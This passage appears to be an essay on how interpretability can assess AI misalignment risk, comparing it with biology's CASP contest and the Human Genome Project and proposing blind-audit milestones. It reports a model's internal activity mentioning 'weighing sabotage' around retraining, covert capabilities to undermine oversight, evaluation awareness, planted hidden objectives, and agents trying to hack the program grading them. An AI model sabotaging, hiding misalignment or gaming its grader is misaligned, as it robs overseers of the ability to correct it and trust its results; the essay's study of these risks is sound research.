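The translations can also raise false alarms. In one conversation, Mythos 5 calmly declined to consent to retraining and said it would not resist, but the translations of its activity mentioned "weighing sabotage". Anthropic cautioned against reading this as the model's real attitude, because the tool sometimes produces made-up content and the conversation was about autonomy and retraining. Without knowing the tool's false-alarm rate, a reader can't tell how much suspicion such a result warrants.

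Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) sets out a more formal argument, with eight main claims. The first is that its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to undermine the company's oversight on purpose. The blog post *making sense of the misalignment risk model* calls this the report's most important claim, because many of the others treat the absence of observed misalignment as evidence that there is none. That reasoning is sound only if the models could not have hidden misalignment. The limitations Anthropic lists include the possibilities that covert capabilities are stronger, and evaluation awareness more common, than the company believes.

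In its September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low", attributing the change to greater uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. So the main change in the rating that year came from what models had done, much as reports of sick infants ended the use of RotaShield. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, complains that such ratings are still ultimately a matter of "vibes", because Anthropic collects a lot of data without making clear which results would change the rating. He still tentatively agrees that the risk from misalignment remains low.

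Outsiders have had limited means of checking these judgements. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the August argument on METR's behalf, using only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but it redacted nothing and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. The reviewers expect different terms for future reviews, and Anthropic has since announced broader access for independent evaluators. When a drug company applies for approval in the United States, the FDA's reviewers receive data on individual patients and can redo the analysis. To do the same for white-box evidence, reviewers would need access to the model's internal activity and to the tools Anthropic used to read it.

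## Milestones that would show a move to engineering

Mowshowitz complained that nobody outside Anthropic can tell which results would change its risk ratings. Biologists who predicted the shapes of proteins had a similar problem in the early 1990s. Many reported success on proteins whose shapes they already knew, which made it hard to tell how well their methods would do on new proteins, so they started a contest to find out.

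### A contest with hidden answers

The computational biologist John Moult and several colleagues first ran the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP) in 1994, and it takes place every two years. Laboratories that have just worked out a protein's shape, or are about to, give the organisers its amino-acid sequence but keep the shape secret. Entrants predict the shape from the sequence, and independent assessors score the predictions without knowing who made them.

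The main score measures how many amino acids are in roughly the right place. If $P_d$ is the percentage of them within $d$ ångströms of their true position (an ångström is about the width of a hydrogen atom), then

$$\text{GDT} = \frac{P_1 + P_2 + P_4 + P_8}{4}.$$

A prediction with 30% of its amino acids within one ångström, 50% within two, 70% within four and 90% within eight would score 60. Moult informally treated a score of about 90 as equal to a laboratory measurement, which gave the field a target long before anyone reached it.

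From 2006 to 2016, the best entrants in CASP, the protein structure prediction contest, typically scored about 40 or less out of 100 on the hardest proteins. DeepMind's first AlphaFold scored 59 on them in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 scored 87 in 2020, with 92 across all the proteins. The organisers had published the decade of low scores as plainly as the later improvement, which is a large part of why other biologists believed the improvement was real. Later rounds also revealed weaknesses. When the contest added RNA in 2022, entrants with older methods beat those who relied on deep learning.

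Extending the trend from 2006 to 2016 would not have predicted what came next, but another part of the contest gave an early sign. Entrants also predicted which amino acids far apart in the chain would touch in the folded protein. The best group got 27% of its most confident predictions right in 2014, 47% in 2016 and 70% in 2018. These contacts severely limit the shapes a protein can take, so people had good reason to expect better shape predictions to follow.

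In medicine, the most useful early results came from changing the suspected cause and observing the effect on the disease itself, as when biologists used the BCR-ABL gene to give mice leukaemia. Raising HDL changed only a measurement, although it also looked like progress.

### What the Human Genome Project measured

The Human Genome Project met nearly all its official goals. In 1998 its leaders planned to finish the sequence by the end of 2003, with no more than one error in 10,000 letters, and to map 100,000 places where people's DNA commonly differs. They declared the sequence finished in April 2003 and had by then mapped 3.7 million such places.

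The public promises were about medicine. In June 2000, President Clinton said the genome would revolutionise the treatment of most, if not all, diseases. Francis Collins, who led the American part of the project, expected tests for people's genetic risk of common diseases within about ten years, and treatment to be completely transformed five to ten years after that.

None of the official goals tested whether the map could do this. In 2010 Nina Paynter and her colleagues in Boston tried one obvious use by checking whether 101 genetic variants that other researchers had linked to heart disease predicted which of about 19,000 women would develop it over 12 years. The variants did not improve predictions based on the usual risk factors, but asking about family history did. Later scores that combine far more variants predict better.

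The Human Genome Project's map was worth making, and the studies that led to Casgevy depended on it. But the project's excellent record of meeting its targets gave almost no indication in 2003 of when treatments would arrive. A count of the features found in a model is a similarly poor guide to when that knowledge will have practical uses.

### Interpretability's published goals

Amodei wrote in April 2025 that Anthropic aimed for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. With less than a month left, the company is not close to that goal. Even its best white-box auditing agents usually missed a planted objective, and Lindsey would not yet rely mainly on the company's internal monitors.

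Even with much better tools, it would be hard to say whether Anthropic had met the goal. Without a list of all of a model's problems, nobody can calculate what share of them a method detects, and Amodei didn't say what would count as reliable. The deadline for his bet on an "MRI for AI" is 2030 at the earliest. *Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026) reports that Neel Nanda doubts any current line of research will produce highly reliable safeguards for superintelligent AI.

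Anthropic also set itself a nearer goal in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of targets. The company describes these targets as "ambitious but achievable", according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. *Previous goals*, Anthropic's archive of targets it has completed or changed, includes one from 19 February 2026 called "Upholding Claude's Constitution", after the document that sets out how Claude should behave. By 1 October, Anthropic's assessments of its models were to use interpretability in a way that revealed something behavioural methods alone did not. The company had high confidence in the rest of this assessment work but only moderate confidence in the interpretability, partly because studying a new model might take longer than releasing it.

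The only change in the July revision was to when Anthropic has to update the public constitution. On 19 October, Anthropic retired the goal. It reported that all its recent system cards included interpretability evidence, and that it had tested its safety arguments on deliberately misaligned models, though less extensively than it had intended. It had also tried checking a sample of training data against the constitution, but stopped the routine checks because they turned up nothing that existing reviews had missed.

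The October update doesn't measure how much interpretability added. The white-box findings in the Mythos 5 system card suggest it added something, so the goal was probably met in part. But including evidence in every system card is an output, like mapping a certain number of variants.

Another target on the same roadmap was much easier to judge. Anthropic wanted an internal method for getting past its biological-weapons safeguards that did at least as well as all the outside hackers it pays to try. Across eight questions and three generations of safeguards, its automated system beat the best human entry in 23 of 24 comparisons and tied in the other. Anthropic did its own scoring, but it had said in advance what the method would be compared against, and the method could have fallen short.

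The roadmap now has no dated goal for alignment or interpretability. Anthropic says it is considering which goals would be most effective and will publish more. The roadmap's remaining targets, which run to July 2027, cover security, misuse, internal monitoring and policy.

Other organisations, apart from OpenAI, have mostly avoided dates. In July 2023 OpenAI gave itself four years to solve the main technical problems of aligning superintelligent AI, partly by automating the search for problems inside models, but it disbanded the team working on this in May 2024. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* commits Google DeepMind's researchers to proxy tasks without setting deadlines. Leo Gao's plan to build interpretable versions of GPT-1 and then GPT-2 has clear steps, but they are also undated.

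*Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control* (Barez, 2026) comes closer to a plan for engineering. Barez objects that current methods "rarely connect understanding to action" and sets out eight research questions. He wants a system that would let a doctor, for example, ask why a model gave some advice and then order a correction, without knowing how the model works.

The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI has discussed acquiring or working with Goodfire, and that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's research. A deal would bring money to the field, but it would show only that the buyer expected the methods to work.

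### Four milestones

A better set of goals would copy CASP and test each level of understanding against answers the researchers don't have. The pass marks below are judgement calls, and other numbers would work as long as they were set before the test.

| Level | Test | Pass mark | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe | Outsiders plant problems in 100 models and leave 100 clean; auditors say what is wrong with each | At least 87 problems correctly named, at most 5 clean models flagged, and better results than a team without white-box tools | Not met |
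| Predict | Researchers submit an explanation, and outsiders use it to forecast behaviour on inputs of a new kind | Half the error of the best forecast from behaviour alone | Not met for a large model; isolated successes in small ones |
| Change | Researchers edit a behaviour; outsiders reword the prompts and then train the model further | At least 95% of the effect survives rewording and 90% survives training, with no unrelated score down by more than one percentage point | Parts met separately |
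| Design | Researchers publish an internal specification before training, and outsiders try to show that the model violates it | Every stated property holds under attack | Met for tiny networks; partly met for where a model stores knowledge |

If auditors named 87 of 100 planted problems, we could be 95% confident that their true success rate on such problems was above 80%. Outsiders should plant the problems, because a company's own staff may unintentionally choose the kind its tools can find. The comparison team matters too, because one auditor caught all of Anthropic's overt saboteurs without looking inside the models.

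Méloux and colleagues think researchers should treat an explanation as a statistical estimate, report its uncertainty and test it against specific alternatives. An easy way to apply this in the contest is to include a few networks with random weights as controls and deduct points from any method that finds a hidden objective in one of them.

A much stricter test of description is available for tiny networks. Hilton describes *surprise accounting*, which measures in bits how much remains unexplained. Suppose a network answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions correctly. To someone with no explanation, who would expect it to guess, that is 1,000 bits of surprise. If an explanation accounts for all the answers but depends on coincidences in the weights worth 40 bits, the total falls to 40. The explanation counts as complete when

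$$S_{\text{explanation}} + S_{\text{remaining}} \le B,$$

where $B$ is the number of bits of optimisation that went into selecting the network. By this standard, a long list of special cases is a poor explanation even if it is accurate, because every special case adds surprise.

For prediction, the contest has to differ from CASP. Nobody could get a protein's shape by simply running the protein on a computer, but anyone with a model's weights can run the model. Entrants would therefore hand over a written explanation or a small program before the organisers chose the inputs, and the program would have to use far less computing power than the model. If a forecast gives probability $p_i$ to a behaviour, and $y_i$ is 1 when the behaviour occurs and 0 when it doesn't, the error over $N$ inputs is

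$$E = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2.$$

A forecaster who always says 50% has an error of 0.25. If the best behavioural forecast had an error of 0.16, an explanation would need an error of 0.08 or less to pass.

Gao and colleagues came closest to such a milestone when they used a circuit in a small sparse model to predict that the model would close long nested lists wrongly. But they chose the behaviour themselves, and there was no competing forecast to compare with theirs. In large models, Anthropic found that a feature's connections help to predict its effects, but it asked readers to treat the result like a colleague's preliminary experiment.

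Separate pieces of work have partly met the milestone for change. AlphaEdit and its successors have reduced side effects, and some beliefs that Anthropic implanted by training seem genuine. No published edit to a large model appears to have passed all three parts at once when tested by outsiders. Surviving further training is the most demanding part, because developers keep training their models, and a repair that wears off unnoticed could be worse than no repair.

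Researchers have met the design milestone only where the specification was simple. Hilton's colleagues built small networks by hand to do exactly what they intended. The best candidate in a language model is Anthropic's modular pretraining, whose specification is roughly that certain dangerous knowledge is only in one module. To test this, outsiders could switch the module off and retrain the model on the missing subject. If it relearned much faster than a model that had never seen the subject, some of the knowledge must have been outside the module. Nobody can yet write a comparable specification for honesty.

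Researchers have not fully met any of the four milestones for a large language model, and they would have to meet them again for each new generation of models. Henry notes that current tools rely on regularities, such as concepts being directions in a model's activity, that might not hold in a superintelligent model. CASP's two-year gap between rounds would be far too long.

### How to plan with both records

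The records of biology and interpretability are both poor guides to when the first milestone will be met. Biology's record suggests a median wait of 17 years, but that figure comes from only four famous successes. Interpretability's record is short and has no repeated test like CASP to show the trend.

One way to combine them is to start with several possible speeds and see which fits the years so far. Suppose the planner gives equal weight to three: interpretability takes as long as biology, goes three times as fast, or goes ten times as fast. The median waits are then 17, 5.7 and 1.7 years. If the chance of success is the same every year, the probability of still waiting after $t$ years with a median wait of $m$ is

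$$2^{-t/m}.$$

Researchers have waited about 6.75 years for this milestone, counting from *Zoom In* in March 2020. A wait at least that long would happen 76% of the time at biology's speed, 44% at three times that speed and 6% at ten times. The weights on the three speeds therefore shift from a third each to about 60%, 35% and 5%, and the chance of meeting the milestone in the next three years falls from 38% to 21%.

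The start date is as debatable here as it was for leukaemia. If a planner counts instead from May 2024, when Anthropic published millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet and showed that changing some of them changed the model's behaviour, the chance is 29%. Both figures would be lower if the planner allowed for the milestone never being met, and higher if the early rounds of a contest showed steady gains. Improvement in a component skill, as happened with predicting protein contacts, would be a better reason to revise either figure than a new count of features.

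AI-run research could quickly make this calculation out of date. Anthropic considers it plausible that, as soon as early 2027, its systems could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large teams of top researchers. If AI tripled the speed of interpretability research, three years would produce as much progress as nine at the old pace, and the chance of success would rise to between 47% and 56%.

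Faster research with AI would also change biology's record, though less. If testing in people takes up a sixth of a 17-year wait and AI makes everything else five times as fast, the wait falls to a little under six years, half of it testing. A planner in 2035 might therefore start from much shorter biological timelines.

Faster interpretability is only useful if it arrives before the models that need it. Let $D$ be the number of years until those models at today's pace, and suppose AI speeds up work on capabilities by a factor $s_C$ and interpretability by $s_I$. The years of interpretability research left, measured at today's pace, are

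$$D \times \frac{s_I}{s_C}.$$

If AI development and interpretability research both go three times as fast, a three-year deadline becomes one year, which holds three years' worth of research, so the chance stays at 21–29%. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it increasingly helps to build the next generation. He thinks that spending even an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. The formula supports him on one point, that delay becomes more valuable as AI does more of the research. In this example, two extra years would add six years' worth of interpretability work and raise the chance to 47–56%. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he still lists how well developers can look inside a model as one of the things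 that determine whether they lose control of it.

AI agents doing the research would also make the milestones less reliable. If a useless method had a 5% chance of passing a test by luck, and agents submitted 100 independent useless methods, at least one would pass more than 99% of the time. CASP limits each group to five predictions per protein. An interpretability contest would need a similar limit, new problems every round, and answers stored where the agents couldn't reach them. Amodei notes that the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July also tried to hack the program grading them.
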